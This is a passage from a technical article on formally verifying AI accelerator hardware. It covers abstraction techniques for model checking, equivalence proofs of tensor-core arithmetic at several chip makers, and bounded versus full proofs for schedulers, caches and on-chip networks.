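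Units in an accelerator may have to wait for each other for many reasons. According to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), control, input/output and computation on the Maia 200 run independently and coordinate through semaphores, shared signals that make one unit wait for another. On the MI455X, a single memory read can deliver data to several cores at once. Verifying that feature requires establishing what happens when one of those cores is not ready to receive the data, which cannot be done with a proof about a core that has its own private memory.

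Lee and Kang's multiprocessor proof holds for any number of cores, so having many copies does not necessarily rule out a proof. But they used a proof assistant, and model checkers need other ways to make the problem smaller.

### Replacing parts of the design

The main remedy is abstraction, in which engineers replace part of a design with a simpler model that allows at least all the original behaviours. Any property that holds for the model therefore also holds for the real design. A counterexample may be a false alarm, though, because it may rely on a behaviour that the real design lacks. Singhal describes a loop in which engineers run the tool, check whether any counterexample is a real bug, and add detail to the model if it is a false alarm. If the tool can't search deep enough, they simplify the model.

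The simplest abstraction is a cut-point. An engineer disconnects a signal from the logic that drives it, and the tool may then give the signal any value at any cycle. Someone verifying a scheduler could cut the outputs of the multipliers, since the scheduler should work whatever numbers they produce. The multipliers then drop out of the cone of influence. A careless cut causes false alarms. If an engineer cuts *b* in the three-flip-flop circuit, the tool will set it to 1 in stage 01 and report a failure that the real circuit can't produce.

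Memories need a slightly more elaborate model, and Yeung and colleagues give code for one that replaces a whole memory with a single word. The word holds the contents of one address, called a symbolic address, which the tool picks before the run starts and keeps fixed. A write to that address updates the word and a read from it returns the word, while reads from other addresses can return anything. The proof has to hold for every possible choice of address, so proving that reads from the chosen address return the last value written covers the whole memory. One block of the MI455X's L2 cache holds 1 MB, or about 8.4 million bits. If its words were 64 bytes long, this model would need only 512 bits for the word and 14 for the address.

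Tracking one word is enough only when the property concerns one address at a time. To check the RISC-V ordering rules for two locations, *x* and *y*, an engineer would have to track two words. The model also causes false alarms if the design depends on what it reads from the other addresses, for example by following pointers stored there.

The same idea works for identical units. Yeung and colleagues describe a crossbar, a switch that connects eight senders to eight receivers. They wrote one set of checks for a single sender and receiver but left the choice of pair open, so the tool examines all 64 pairs. This is safer than checking only sender 0 and receiver 0 and arguing that the rest are alike, because the crossbar gives some senders priority over others, and a proof about one pair might not hold for another.

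Counters and queues need models that reach distant states in fewer cycles. An abstract counter can jump ahead instead of counting one by one, so a value 8,191 cycles away may be one cycle away in the model. Yeung and colleagues left the queue size open, allowing anything from three entries up to the real size. A three-entry queue fills in three cycles, so the tool can soon check what happens when a queue is full, and the proof still covers the real size because it is in the allowed range. Fixing the queue at three entries would be faster still, but the proof would then be about a different design, and someone would have to argue that the difference does not matter.

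Data colouring, a method named after Pierre Wolper, helps with blocks that move data without looking at it. The engineer replaces each item, however wide, with a single bit. The input is a stream of zeros with exactly two ones in it, side by side, and the tool chooses where they come. The output must show the same pattern:

0 0 … 0 1 1 0 0 …

If the block loses one of the marked items, only one 1 comes out. If it duplicates one, three 1s come out. If it reorders them relative to other items, a 0 can appear between them. The marked pair can be anywhere in the stream, so the check covers every item. A queue of sixteen 512-bit items then needs 16 bits of data storage instead of 8,192.

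Colouring works only if the block treats all values alike, and some accelerator hardware does not. NVIDIA describes a Rubin feature that compresses intermediate results as it loads them, keeping the nonzero values and a record of their positions. Single-bit stand-ins can't show whether such a unit works correctly, because its behaviour depends on the values themselves.

### Proving the parts separately

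Engineers also divide a design into blocks and use assume-guarantee reasoning, as the CHERIoT-Ibex team did. They verify each block under assumptions about its neighbours, then prove that the neighbours satisfy those assumptions.

The argument looks circular when two blocks depend on each other. Suppose a tool proves that A never sends a bad message as long as B has not sent one, and that B never sends one as long as A has not. If a bad message ever occurred, there would have to be a first one. Its sender would have broken its rule before receiving anything bad, and the proof about that sender excludes this. (If messages can cross within a single clock tick, the engineer also has to rule out a loop inside that tick.)

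The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If units A and B each send a message only after receiving one from the other, then each will eventually send if the other does, but neither ever sends anything. Block-by-block proofs can miss deadlocks in this way, so proving progress requires a separate argument about the order in which units wait for one another.

### Following one tag out of 256

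Singhal combines several of these techniques in his example of the load/store unit that can run out of tags. The unit attaches an 8-bit tag to every request it sends to memory, so that it can match the reply to the request. A block called the tag allocator keeps the free tags in a linked list with 256 entries. It grants tags on request, and the unit returns each one after use. A tool needs 256 cycles to empty the list. The tags can end up in the list in any order, and a full list has 256! possible orders, a number with 507 digits.

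Singhal replaces the allocator with a model that follows only one tag, number 79. The model has two states: H, in which the allocator has tag 79, and D, in which it doesn't. It starts in H, moves to D when it grants tag 79, and moves back to H when the unit returns tag 79. It keeps no record of the other 255 tags. Its outputs have to obey three rules:

- One cycle after a request, the allocator either grants a tag or signals that it is empty.
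- In state H, it never signals that it is empty.
- In state D, it never grants tag 79.

The model is otherwise unconstrained. For example, it can grant tag 79 first and then immediately signal that it is empty, so the tool reaches the out-of-tags situation within a few cycles.

The replacement is sound because a correct allocator always follows these rules. Its list can't be empty while tag 79 is on it, and the allocator can't supply tag 79 unless the tag is on the list. Every run of the unit with a correct allocator is therefore also a possible run with the model, so any property that holds in all runs with the model also holds for the real unit.

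The model can also do things that a correct allocator can't, such as granting tag 12 twice in a row. Checks on requests with tag 12 could then raise false alarms, so the engineer checks only requests with tag 79. One such check is that no two outstanding requests both carry tag 79. To cover the other tags, the engineer can let the tool choose which tag to follow, as it chose the memory address. The model then needs one bit for its state and eight for the tag, compared with at least 2,048 bits for the list it replaces.

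The engineer still has to prove that the real allocator obeys the three rules, which the proof about the load/store unit assumed. The tool checks them on the allocator's RTL alone. This second proof assumes that the unit never returns tag 79 while the allocator already has it, and the engineer proves that as a property of the load/store unit, with the model in place of the allocator. The unit must also eventually return tag 79 whenever the allocator has granted it. This should follow from the memory's obligation to reply, which avoids the kind of circular dependency that leads to deadlock. The real list still takes 256 cycles to empty, but the tool now has to analyze only one very small block.

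The second proof also catches mistakes in the model. Singhal's allocator has an input that puts all the tags back at once and another that removes a tag, but his two-state diagram reacts only to grants and returns. If tag 79 is out and the unit puts all the tags back, the model stays in state D, although the real list now contains tag 79 and the allocator may grant it. When the tool checks the real RTL, it will report that the allocator granted tag 79 while the model was in D, and the engineer will have to add the missing transition to the model.

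Nobody had to trust the model in this example, but someone had to invent it, and it works for only one kind of block. Even good models don't guarantee full proofs. For a cache controller in an on-chip network, Yeung and colleagues used cut-points, symbolic choices, data colouring and extra starting states, and verified the tag and data paths separately. The tool fully proved 76 percent of the 496 properties and gave only bounded proofs for the rest, though these reached the depth the team required.

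## Can the arithmetic of tensor cores be proved correct?

A tensor core's result depends almost entirely on its current operands, so tensor cores largely avoid the deep states that limit model checkers to bounded proofs. But they have too many possible inputs to test them all, and multiplication is one of the hardest operations for automatic solvers. AMD nevertheless proved seven deep-learning instructions correct in 2017, and Intel has since verified units that compute a whole small matrix.

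### Counting the inputs

Each entry of the matrix that a tensor core produces is a dot product of *n* terms plus a number *c*, the accumulator, which often holds the running total from earlier operations:

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ + c

If each *a* and *b* has *t* bits and *c* has *u* bits, there are 2²ⁿᵗ⁺ᵘ possible inputs. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a million per second, which would be fast for an RTL simulation. FP32 is the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format, FP64 is a wider version of it, and FP16, FP8 and FP4 are narrower ones.

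| Operation | Input bits | Time to try every input |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiplication | 32 | 72 minutes |
| One FP32 multiplication | 64 | 585,000 years |
| 2 FP16 products plus an FP32 accumulator | 96 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years |
| 4 FP8 products plus an FP32 accumulator | 96 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years |
| 8 FP4 products plus an FP32 accumulator | 96 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years |
| 4 FP16 products plus an FP16 accumulator | 146 | 2.8 × 10³⁰ years |
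| 8 FP64 products plus an FP64 accumulator | 1,090 | over 10³¹⁴ years |

The counts in the last two rows come from *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Designs*, an Intel paper by Morini, Zorn and colleagues. These counts include two extra bits to choose among four rounding modes. The three rows with 96 bits show that narrower formats do not make exhaustive testing easier if designers use the saved bits for more terms.

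Random testing finds common bugs but not the rarest ones. Morini and colleagues found bugs that affect fewer than one input in 2⁵⁰. At a million random inputs per second, a simulation would take about 36 years on average to trigger such a bug.

### Comparing a C program with a circuit

To verify arithmetic units, engineers mostly use C-to-RTL equivalence checking. They write the intended calculation as a C or C++ program, then use a tool to try to prove that the circuit always gives the same answer.

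The tool turns the program into a graph in which every operation is a node and every variable is a bundle of bits. The program has no clock, but the RTL may spread the calculation over several pipeline stages, so the tool makes one copy of the RTL's logic for each cycle until the result comes out, as in bounded model checking. It then uses a solver to look for operands that give different results in the program and the RTL. If there are none, and nothing left over from earlier operations can affect the result, this fully proves that the two are equivalent.

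A solver can prove two designs equivalent much more easily if they resemble each other. Tools look for points inside the designs that always carry the same value, prove those equal first, and use the results to prove the rest. *Next Frontier in Formal Verification*, a joint presentation by Yeung, Rathi and colleagues, describes how Google's engineers checked two multipliers for cryptography, one with 128-bit inputs and one with 64-bit inputs. The tool proved the larger one within minutes but could not finish the smaller one in 24 hours, because its RTL had few points in common with the C program. The engineers eventually proved it by splitting the problem into cases and using different solvers for different parts.

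Ordinary multipliers often have this problem. One way to multiply 13 by 11 is to write 11 as 1 + 2 + 8 and add 13, 26 and 104, which gives running totals of 13, 39 and 143. Another is to write 11 as 16 − 4 − 1, which gives running totals of 208, 156 and 143. Only the final totals agree. Designers use the second kind of recoding, known as Booth encoding, because it reduces the number of rows to add. An FP32 multiplier multiplies 24-bit numbers, so without recoding it must add 24 rows of 24 bits. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the solvers z3 and cvc5 and Lean's built-in solver all stalled on FP32 multiplication.

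Floating-point addition causes a different difficulty. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and its value is usually:

(−1)ˢⁱᵍⁿ × 1.mantissa × 2ᵉˣᵖᵒⁿᵉⁿᵗ

Before adding two numbers, the circuit has to shift one of them until their exponents match. Suppose a format keeps four binary digits and the circuit adds 13, which is 1.101 × 2³ in binary, and 1.375, which is 1.011 × 2⁰:

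1.101000 × 2³ + 0.001011 × 2³ = 1.110011 × 2³

The circuit then drops the last three digits and rounds the result to 1.110 × 2³, or 14. Different exponents would change the shift and the digits that decide the rounding. When the signs differ, the leading digits may cancel, and the result then needs a second shift. The solver has to handle every combination of shifts at once. Zhao calculates that the shift can reach 421 places in the FP32 fused multiply-add, which computes *a* × *b* + *c* and rounds only once.

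### AMD's five levels

AMD's engineers broke the problem into pieces that a solver could handle. Wang and Zhu, in *Formal Verification on Deep Learning Instructions of GPU*, explain the method with an instruction that multiplies two pairs of FP16 numbers and adds both products to an FP32 number. It is an illustration, not a real AMD instruction. The tool cannot prove it in one go, so the engineers divide it repeatedly:

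1. They separate inputs that contain infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 ÷ 0). The tool proves these special cases but not the ordinary ones.
2. For ordinary numbers, they first prove that the C program and the RTL multiply the mantissas correctly. The tool may then assume this, but it still cannot prove the final result.
3. They separate the addition from the steps after it. If the tool may assume that the sums agree, it can prove the final result. It cannot yet prove that they do agree.
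4. The sums look different because the C program converts its FP16 inputs to FP32 first, which shifts the mantissas and changes the exponents. The engineers make a separate case for each possible difference between the exponents in C and RTL. There are 22 cases, and the tool proves 21.
5. They split the last case according to which of the three addends has the largest exponent. The tool proves all of the resulting cases, which completes the proof.

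Levels 1, 4 and 5 use case-splitting, and levels 2 and 3 use assume-guarantee reasoning inside one calculation. The tool also checks that the pieces together imply the original claim, so it catches any missing case.

Splitting helps because the number of steps in a proof tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a problem with 60 variables took 2⁶⁰ steps, two problems with 30 variables each would take only 2³¹ steps in total. Wang and Zhu admit that the rule is not strict. The parts must interact as little as possible, and people have to find such parts by hand.

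Sometimes engineers also rewrite the C program so that it resembles the RTL. Wang and Zhu show how to replace a 32-bit multiplication with four 16-bit ones, because a circuit may never compute the full product in one place. The correct replacement is:

A × B = A₀B₀ + 2¹⁶(A₀B₁ + A₁B₀) + 2³²A₁B₁

Here A₀ and B₀ are the lower halves of the numbers, and A₁ and B₁ are the upper halves. The code printed in the paper adds the four products without the shifts by 16 and 32 places, so it would give wrong answers. The code is only an illustration, but the mistake shows how easily a rewrite can introduce errors into the reference model. Google's engineers left their C model unchanged to avoid this risk.

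AMD proved each of its seven real instructions correct in less than an hour and a half. The proof for the floating-point instruction ran as 30 parallel threads, the longest of which took 82 minutes. The proofs for the six fixed-point instructions, which need no alignment, each ran on a single thread. Two instructions with eight multiplications took about a minute each, whereas one with four took an hour, so the number of multiplications is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof. By comparison, several hours of simulation per instruction had achieved only very low coverage.

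### The same method at other companies

Google's engineers expected to verify their FP32 multiplier easily against a C model from the open-source library SoftFloat. After 24 hours the tool had no result, and they found that the RTL had an unusual structure. They then used a specialised solver to prove that the circuit computes the 48-bit product of the mantissas correctly. With this result as an assumption, the original tool finished the proof within five minutes. The work revealed bugs in normalisation, rounding and the handling of subnormals, which are numbers too small for the usual leading 1.

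Qualcomm has the longest record of this kind. Its GPU team says in the presentation by Yeung and colleagues that it has used C-to-RTL checking for more than eight years, on over 20 arithmetic blocks, and has found hundreds of bugs in RTL and models. For arithmetic logic units and format converters, these checks have completely replaced simulation, and they save two to four person-months per project. These blocks are in a mobile GPU's shader unit, its general-purpose processor, not in a tensor core.

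Amazon's engineers report a similar experience with an AI accelerator. Lou, Ji and colleagues, in *End-to-End Framework for Novel Datatype Arithmetic Verification*, verified 13 FP16 functions, including division and square root, in eight weeks: three on the test plan and C model, one on setting up the tool and four on getting the proofs to finish. The tool found 11 bugs across the RTL and C model. In one, the RTL computed the square root of 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive FP16 number, as NaN instead of 2⁻¹². Simulation had found none of the seven bugs the paper describes. The unit they verified handles operations on individual elements, though, not matrix multiplication.

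*Navigating Complexity to Convergence* (Phadke and Eranki, 2025), from Intel, gives the most detailed account of the difficulties. It describes the verification of an FP32 fused multiply-add unit with a wider exponent than the standard format. Even for inputs that bypass the multiplier, such as zero and NaN, 57 of the 77 cases tried with standard techniques had not finished after 20 hours. Phadke and Eranki then split the inputs further by exponent and moved constraints from inside the unit to its boundary, which kept the solver from exploring impossible inputs. After these changes, the bypass proofs, now 156 cases, took four to five hours and the others took eight to twelve. The whole job took four to six weeks, compared with the 12 to 14 they say standard techniques can take. They list tensor cores as future work.

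### From a dot product to a matrix

Another Intel group had already verified units that multiply matrices. *Raising the Bar* (Puri, Eranki and Jampana, 2023) describes one with about 5,000 lines of code and 120,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is roughly half a million transistors, compared with the estimate above of about 300 million for the distinct logic of an AMD core. The group verified the multiply-accumulate part and the final adder separately, splitting each by number format, and found more than 15 bugs in the RTL and the C++ model.

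Morini, Zorn and colleagues give the fullest account in *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Units*. The hardest unit they verified works in double precision (FP64). It computes a long dot product by adding two shorter ones, so they first proved the shorter ones correct and then assumed those results in the proof of the longer one.

The single multiplication at the bottom of this chain was unexpectedly difficult to verify. Designers had added registers that switch off to save power, so the specialised solvers no longer recognised the circuit as a multiplier. The team had to prove each stage separately: the Booth encoding, the rows to be added, the circuit that reduces them, and the final sum. The proofs took a few hours on Intel's computing farm.

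They then extended the proof from one entry of the result matrix to all of them by using a symmetry of matrix multiplication, which saved them from repeating the comparison with C++ for every entry. In R = A × B + C, swapping two columns of B and the same two columns of C swaps those columns of R. The team placed two copies of the RTL side by side and swapped the first and second columns in the inputs of one copy. The tool proved that the second entry of the original copy always equals the first entry of the swapped one. Since the first entry was already proved to match the C++ model, the second must match it too. They did this for every column and used a similar argument for the rows.

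The argument compares RTL with RTL, which usually gives the tool many matching points. It also does not assume that the copies of a circuit are identical, so it can find a copy that is wrongly connected. The team found more than 20 bugs, some of them through the symmetry proofs. The longest run took less than 24 hours, so engineers can repeat the whole proof after a design change.

*A streamlined approach to validate floating point matrix multiplication with formal* describes a less successful attempt using a Siemens tool. The team wrote properties from ready-made building blocks and found bugs within minutes. But the tool completed full proofs only for restricted cases and gave bounded proofs for the rest.

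### Ways around the multiplier

Algebra offers an alternative to comparing bits. Take a circuit that adds two bits *x* and *y* and produces a sum bit *s* and a carry bit *k*. The specification is 2*k* + *s* = *x* + *y*. In the circuit, *k* = *xy* and *s* = *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, and substituting these gives:

2*xy* + *x* + *y* − 2*xy* = *x* + *y*

Symbolic computer algebra can prove a whole multiplier correct without trying any values. It works back from the outputs to the inputs, and the circuit is correct if the leftover terms cancel. *Scalable Verification for Dot-Product Architectures using Symbolic Computer Algebra* (Weingarten, Datta and Drechsler, 2026) applies this method to dot products. The specification is the formula for the dot product, so the proof doesn't need a complicated C model. However, floating-point rounding has no such simple formula.

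Temel and Hunt (2021), in *Sound and Automated Verification of Real-World RTL Multipliers*, use automatic rewriting rules instead. Their method, which they describe as very efficient, also covers multiply-accumulate and dot-product designs with Booth encoding. However, Arm's Manjrekar (2025), in *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL books*, writes that fully automatic methods "do not scale well". He divides the task into proving that the rows of partial products add up to the product and that the circuit adds them correctly.

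Zhao proved that an FP32 fused multiply-add circuit rounds correctly for all 2⁹⁶ inputs, and the hardest part of the proof did not require reasoning about the multiplier. The project has two versions of the circuit. One uses a 470-bit adder, wide enough that alignment never loses a bit, and is simple but slow. The other keeps 98 bits and uses one extra bit to record whether any dropped bit was a 1. Both contain the same multiplier, so Zhao could prove that they agree without specifying what the multiplier computes. A separate Lean proof shows that the wide version rounds correctly, treating the product as a single multiplication of whole numbers. Together the proofs take about 9,000 lines of Lean.

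The fast version reached 268 megahertz with an open standard-cell library, whereas AMD's MI455X runs at up to 2.4 gigahertz. A commercial unit would be more heavily optimised and harder to match with a simple reference, but the same two-step argument could still apply.

### FP8, FP4 and shared scales

Multipliers for narrow formats are almost trivial to verify. Two FP8 numbers have 65,536 possible combinations and two FP4 numbers have 256, so simulation can check every product. Zhao automatically proved multiplication correct for all 2³² inputs in BF16, a 16-bit format with only seven mantissa bits. For the open-source accelerator Gemmini, *TensorLift* (2026) used z3 to verify the integer multiply-accumulate core over all 2⁶⁰ inputs, but it tested composed operations such as convolution without proving them correct.

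The hard part is then the sum and its rounding. In MXFP4, a format used for AI models, 32 FP4 numbers share one 8-bit scale. A dot product of two such blocks with an FP32 accumulator has 304 input bits. But an FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, so every product is a multiple of 0.25 between −36 and 36. Four times the sum of 32 products is therefore an integer between −4,608 and 4,608, which fits in 14 bits. The circuit needs no alignment until it applies the scales and adds the accumulator.

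*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) turns questions about MXFP4 dot products into exact integer problems by using the format's small set of values and shared exponent. The paper covers where the scale is applied in the calculation, not RTL, but a proof about a circuit could also begin by converting the problem to integers.

Accumulating in a wider format also makes it less clear which result counts as correct. Zhao's BF16 multiply-add follows the convention of tensor cores and rounds its result to FP32, then again to BF16. Rounding twice can change the result. For example, rounding 1.46 to 1.5 and then to a whole number gives 2, while rounding it directly gives 1. For a small fraction of inputs, the unit's result differs in the last digit from a correctly rounded one, although an earlier argument in the project had claimed that the second rounding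 was harmless. The final proof therefore shows only that the unit performs the two roundings as intended.

*Formal Verification of the IEEE P3109 Standard for Binary Floating-Point Formats* (Wintersteiger, 2025) applies formal verification to a standard that defines newer machine-learning formats. For hardware inputs that can hold either 16-bit or 8-bit data, Puri and colleagues proved each format as a separate case. Lou and colleagues planned to extend their method to FP8, FP6, FP4 and shared scales but had not yet done so.

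### Errors in the C model

Like any equivalence check, a C-to-RTL proof misses mistakes that both descriptions share, and mistakes in the C model are common enough to matter. In Intel's 2023 project, the model represented some negative results in one's complement, which inverts every bit, instead of two's complement, which also adds 1, so it rounded some very small negative numbers the wrong way. The comparison exposed this only because the RTL did not share the mistake. Puri and colleagues also had the tool check assertions inside the C++ program, one of which revealed wrong limits for the exponent.

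Morini and colleagues went further and built their models from a library that uses the same code for every number format. They tested the library exhaustively against an independent one on formats up to a limit of 10 to 20 bits, and used equivalence checking to compare it with SoftFloat for common formats. This is strong evidence, though not a proof for every width. Arm can fill that gap with a proof, using the method Manjrekar describes. One tool compares the RTL with a C model, and another translates that model into ACL2, a proof assistant, where engineers prove that it meets a mathematical specification.

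Some engineers write the reference model in the same language as the design instead of in C. At Infineon, Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, compared a SystemVerilog floating-point adder with a SystemVerilog reference model, one stage at a time. The two had the same structure, which made the proof easier, but a reference that follows the design so closely is more likely to repeat its mistakes. Their theorem also excludes subnormal numbers, where other teams found bugs.

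In *Precision Unveiled*, Kamble, Choradia and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) proved a weaker property, which lets an accelerator's dot products differ from a CPU's by a bounded amount. The two can differ without either having a bug, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, because each sum rounds back down, whereas adding 2 gives 16,777,218. The engineers searched for the smallest number N such that the two results never differ by N or more units in the last place, and proved that bound for all allowed inputs. The bound is useful for predicting how a model will behave on different hardware, but the check would miss a bug that causes a smaller error.

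These teams could all write a reference model because they knew what their unit should compute. Outsiders often don't know this, because vendors don't document the exact arithmetic of their tensor cores, as *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Long calculations and the logic that feeds the unit

Engineers often begin by verifying a single operation in an otherwise empty pipeline, but this can miss bugs that appear only when operations overlap. Both Intel teams later allowed operations to follow one another. The tool then often returned inconclusive results for Morini and colleagues, so they needed additional proof techniques.

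If each entry in an AI model's matrix multiplication is a dot product of 8,192 terms and the unit handles eight at a time, computing an entry takes 1,024 operations, each of which adds to the total from the one before. The arithmetic proof extends easily to this case because it holds for every possible accumulator value. If the first operation is correct and each later one receives the right total, the final result matches the arithmetic model. But the proof doesn't cover whether the unit receives the right total, or the right *a* and *b*, at each step.

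Intel separately verified a controller that fetches operands from registers and tells the arithmetic unit when to start. *Complexity Conquered* (Saurabh, Dabur and colleagues, 2024) describes this block, which has fewer than 200,000 gates and about 10,000 flip-flops and can keep data in local storage to avoid reading it again. At first the tool could prove only about a quarter of the properties. The team raised that share considerably by dividing the controller into three parts, shortening its queues and adding simpler helper properties. They accepted bounded proofs for the rest.

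They found 14 bugs, five of them only after these changes. In one, the controller switched incorrectly between the ports that fetch operands and sent corrupted data to the arithmetic unit. In another, it accepted a new instruction when every port was already busy. A third problem was in the specification. The designers had assumed that once a conflict over the registers was resolved, the controller would receive all its data in consecutive cycles. The first constraints included the same assumption, so the tool found nothing wrong. When the engineers replaced them with a model of how the registers grant access, the tool found a case where the data arrived with gaps. Intel changed the priority order and added a safeguard against data corruption.

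## Can the schedulers, caches and on-chip network be proved correct?

A correct multiplier still gives wrong results if it receives the wrong operands, and Intel found bugs of this kind in the controller of its arithmetic unit. The schedulers, caches and on-chip network contain the logic that controls what goes where, and when. AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm have verified such logic in their GPUs with model checkers, and found many bugs that simulation was unlikely to find. But their published proofs cover only single blocks or small groups of blocks, and many are bounded.

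### What control logic has to guarantee

A block that moves data must not lose, duplicate or corrupt it, or change its order where order matters. It must also keep an accurate count of free space. In many on-chip networks, a unit may send a packet only if it holds a credit, which stands for one free place in the receiver's buffer. It uses the credit when it sends the packet and gets it back when the receiver frees the place. If the receiver fails to return a credit, the credit has leaked, and the sender treats that place as occupied until the next reset. After enough leaks, the sender stops sending even though the buffer is empty. A scheduler can leak registers or local memory in the same way.

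Control logic must also keep making progress. Besides deadlock, it must avoid starvation, in which one requester never gets its turn even though the rest of the chip works normally. This can happen when higher-priority traffic keeps going first.

Engineers usually write these requirements in SystemVerilog. For example, "a switch never sends out a packet unless it contains one" becomes:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
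    packet_out |-> in_flight > 0);
```

The tool checks this at every rising clock edge except during reset. The sign `|->` means "implies, in the same cycle", and `in_flight` is a counter that the engineer adds to the test set-up. It goes up when a packet enters the switch and down when one leaves. A single bad cycle violates the property, which makes it a safety property. Progress needs a liveness property:

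```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
    in_flight > 0 |-> s_eventually packet_out);
```

Simulation can't refute the property that a packet eventually leaves, because after any finite run the packet might still leave a cycle later. A model checker can refute it by finding a loop of states that the design could repeat forever without sending the packet.

Liveness checks often fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a neighbouring unit that refuses packets forever. The engineer must then add a fairness constraint, for example that the neighbour always accepts another packet eventually. Arm (2020) warns that such constraints are difficult to write, can mask bugs and carry a high risk of circular reasoning, and that engineers may be unable to prove them on the neighbouring block.

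Saraogi, Borkar and Singh (2025), in *Catching the Unseen*, verify a caching and ordering unit in an NVIDIA Tegra chip without fairness constraints. At a moment the tool chooses, new requests stop and all outstanding replies arrive promptly. The unit must then empty within N cycles, a limit the engineers calculate from the design. This is a safety property, so it is easier to check than a liveness property. However, it misses starvation caused by a steady stream of other requests, because the blocked request gets through once the stream stops.

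One engineer found 102 bugs in five months, 20 of them deep corner cases. In one, a request misses the cache and goes out to memory, and a later request overlaps with it. The unit should hold the later request until the reply to the earlier one arrives. But if the later request arrives in the same cycle as that reply, the unit puts it on hold just as it processes the release. No other reply will release the later request, so it waits forever. A random simulation would have to hit that exact cycle to expose the bug.

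### AMD's resource manager

A GPU can't start a group of threads until it has enough free registers, local memory and other resources for them. *Formal Proof for GPU Resource Management* (Zhu, Yan and Wang) describes how AMD verified the block that makes this decision. The block is part arbiter and part scheduler, with about 13,000 lines of code and 224,000 standard cells (ready-made logic gates). It manages six types of resource and keeps a mask for each, with one bit per item, where 1 means free and 0 means in use.

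The engineers couldn't write a reference model to predict which items the block will allocate, because the choice depends on the exact timing of the requests. Instead, they checked that every choice is legal. The block must never allocate an item in use, a free item must never be released, and no item may be allocated and released at the same time. The tool needs to track only one item, which it chooses freely, as with the symbolic memory address described earlier.

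Even with a single compute core and one type of resource, the tool reached only 21 cycles in ten hours. The engineers therefore let the mask start in any legal state, instead of with every item free. A single allocation from an arbitrary mask covers all possible allocations. An allocation takes four cycles and a release takes five, so they required a depth of six, which includes one cycle as a safety margin. The tool reached that depth in under half an hour for a typical resource and in almost six hours for the largest.

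The verification was finished by the usual criteria, since every output had a check, every check had reached the required depth, and code coverage was nearly 100 percent. The engineers then deliberately broke the design in four ways, making it allocate too many or too few items or release too many or too few, and all the proofs still succeeded.

Suppose a program returns eight registers and the faulty block frees only seven. The eighth stays marked as in use, so the block never allocates it again. This breaks none of the legality rules. Eventually the block would run out of registers and a request would wait forever, but that takes far more than six cycles. The arbitrary starting state made the leak even harder to detect, because a mask with a leaked register looks like a legal one.

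Zhu and colleagues added two checks that compare the mask with the tool's own record after each allocation and release. These caught all four faults within 30 seconds. An automatic tool then inserted 698 more faults, and the checks missed about a third of them. Some of the missed faults were harmless or fell under other checks, but 172 were in the logic that searches for free items. The abstraction had disconnected that logic from the mask, so the logic still needed its own check.

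Checks on the eight-by-eight crossbar mentioned earlier did much better in a similar test. Attendees at a 2015 conference inserted 73 bugs into the design, and the checks caught every one, according to Yeung and colleagues. A crossbar's correct output follows closely from its inputs, so engineers can check it directly, but AMD's block may choose any free item, which leaves more room for faults that look like legitimate choices.

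### When is a bounded proof as good as a full one?

AMD got its six-cycle figure using a method that engineers at Samsung and Oski, a verification company, had published. In *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, Kim, Park and colleagues argue that a bounded proof is "equivalent to a full proof" if all interesting behaviour occurs within the bound. For a safety property, this is strictly true if the circuit can reach all its reachable states within the bound, as the three-flip-flop circuit could in two cycles. For large blocks, engineers rely on the required proof depth, which is an estimate.

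Kim and colleagues work through an example, the crossbar that connects eight cores to the L2 cache in the open-source OpenSPARC T1 processor. It has over 30,000 flip-flops. They raised their estimate in steps:

| What the proof should cover | Cycles after reset |
|---|---|
| A request of two packets crosses the empty crossbar | 5 |
| The last of the 18 places in a destination's queue fills up | 21 |
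| The same, with two-packet requests and stalls | 23 |
| Safety margin of one cycle | 24 |

The tool took two and a half hours to reach 13 cycles. From its progress, the engineers estimated that 24 cycles would take 991 days. They narrowed the data and let the queue's read and write counters start at any value, as long as both started at the same one. This made the last place in the queue reachable in far fewer cycles after reset and reduced the required depth to nine cycles, which the tool reached in 149 seconds.

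Kim and colleagues describe many of the steps in such an estimate as "subjective", and on one project they had to redo the analysis after a simulation revealed a condition they had overlooked. Coverage figures don't remove the problem. In a second example, a small on-chip network, the tool had exercised all the code by cycle 20 and found its last counterexample at cycle 19, but the deepest corner case on the engineers' list took 29 cycles to reach. The engineers continued to cycle 31, but if they had relied on coverage alone, they could have stopped at cycle 20.

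Engineers can avoid the estimate by using *k*-induction, as the CHERIoT-Ibex team did. AMD took a partial step by letting the mask start in any legal state, but it started the rest of the block from reset. A bug that needs both an unusual mask and a long sequence of events elsewhere in the block could therefore still appear after cycle six.

Bounded proofs are weakest for progress properties. A tool that has searched the first 31 cycles can show that no request waited longer than, say, 20 cycles during that time, but not that every later request will finish.

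### GPU caches

When several GPU cores request data from the L2 cache, a block called the request coalescer combines their requests and later passes the replies back. Yeung and colleagues report that the coalescer never deadlocks across its virtual channels. These are streams of traffic that share wires but have separate buffers, so one can move while another is stuck. An engineer with about a year's experience did the work in six and a half months, with an expert helping for a fifth of that time. They found 57 bugs, including seven corner cases. To make the proofs feasible, they shrank the queues and a lookup memory and left out one submodule, so a further argument is needed to extend the result to the full-size block.

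The cache controller for which the tool fully proved 76 percent of the properties had 76 bugs. The engineers thought simulation would probably have missed 29 of them.

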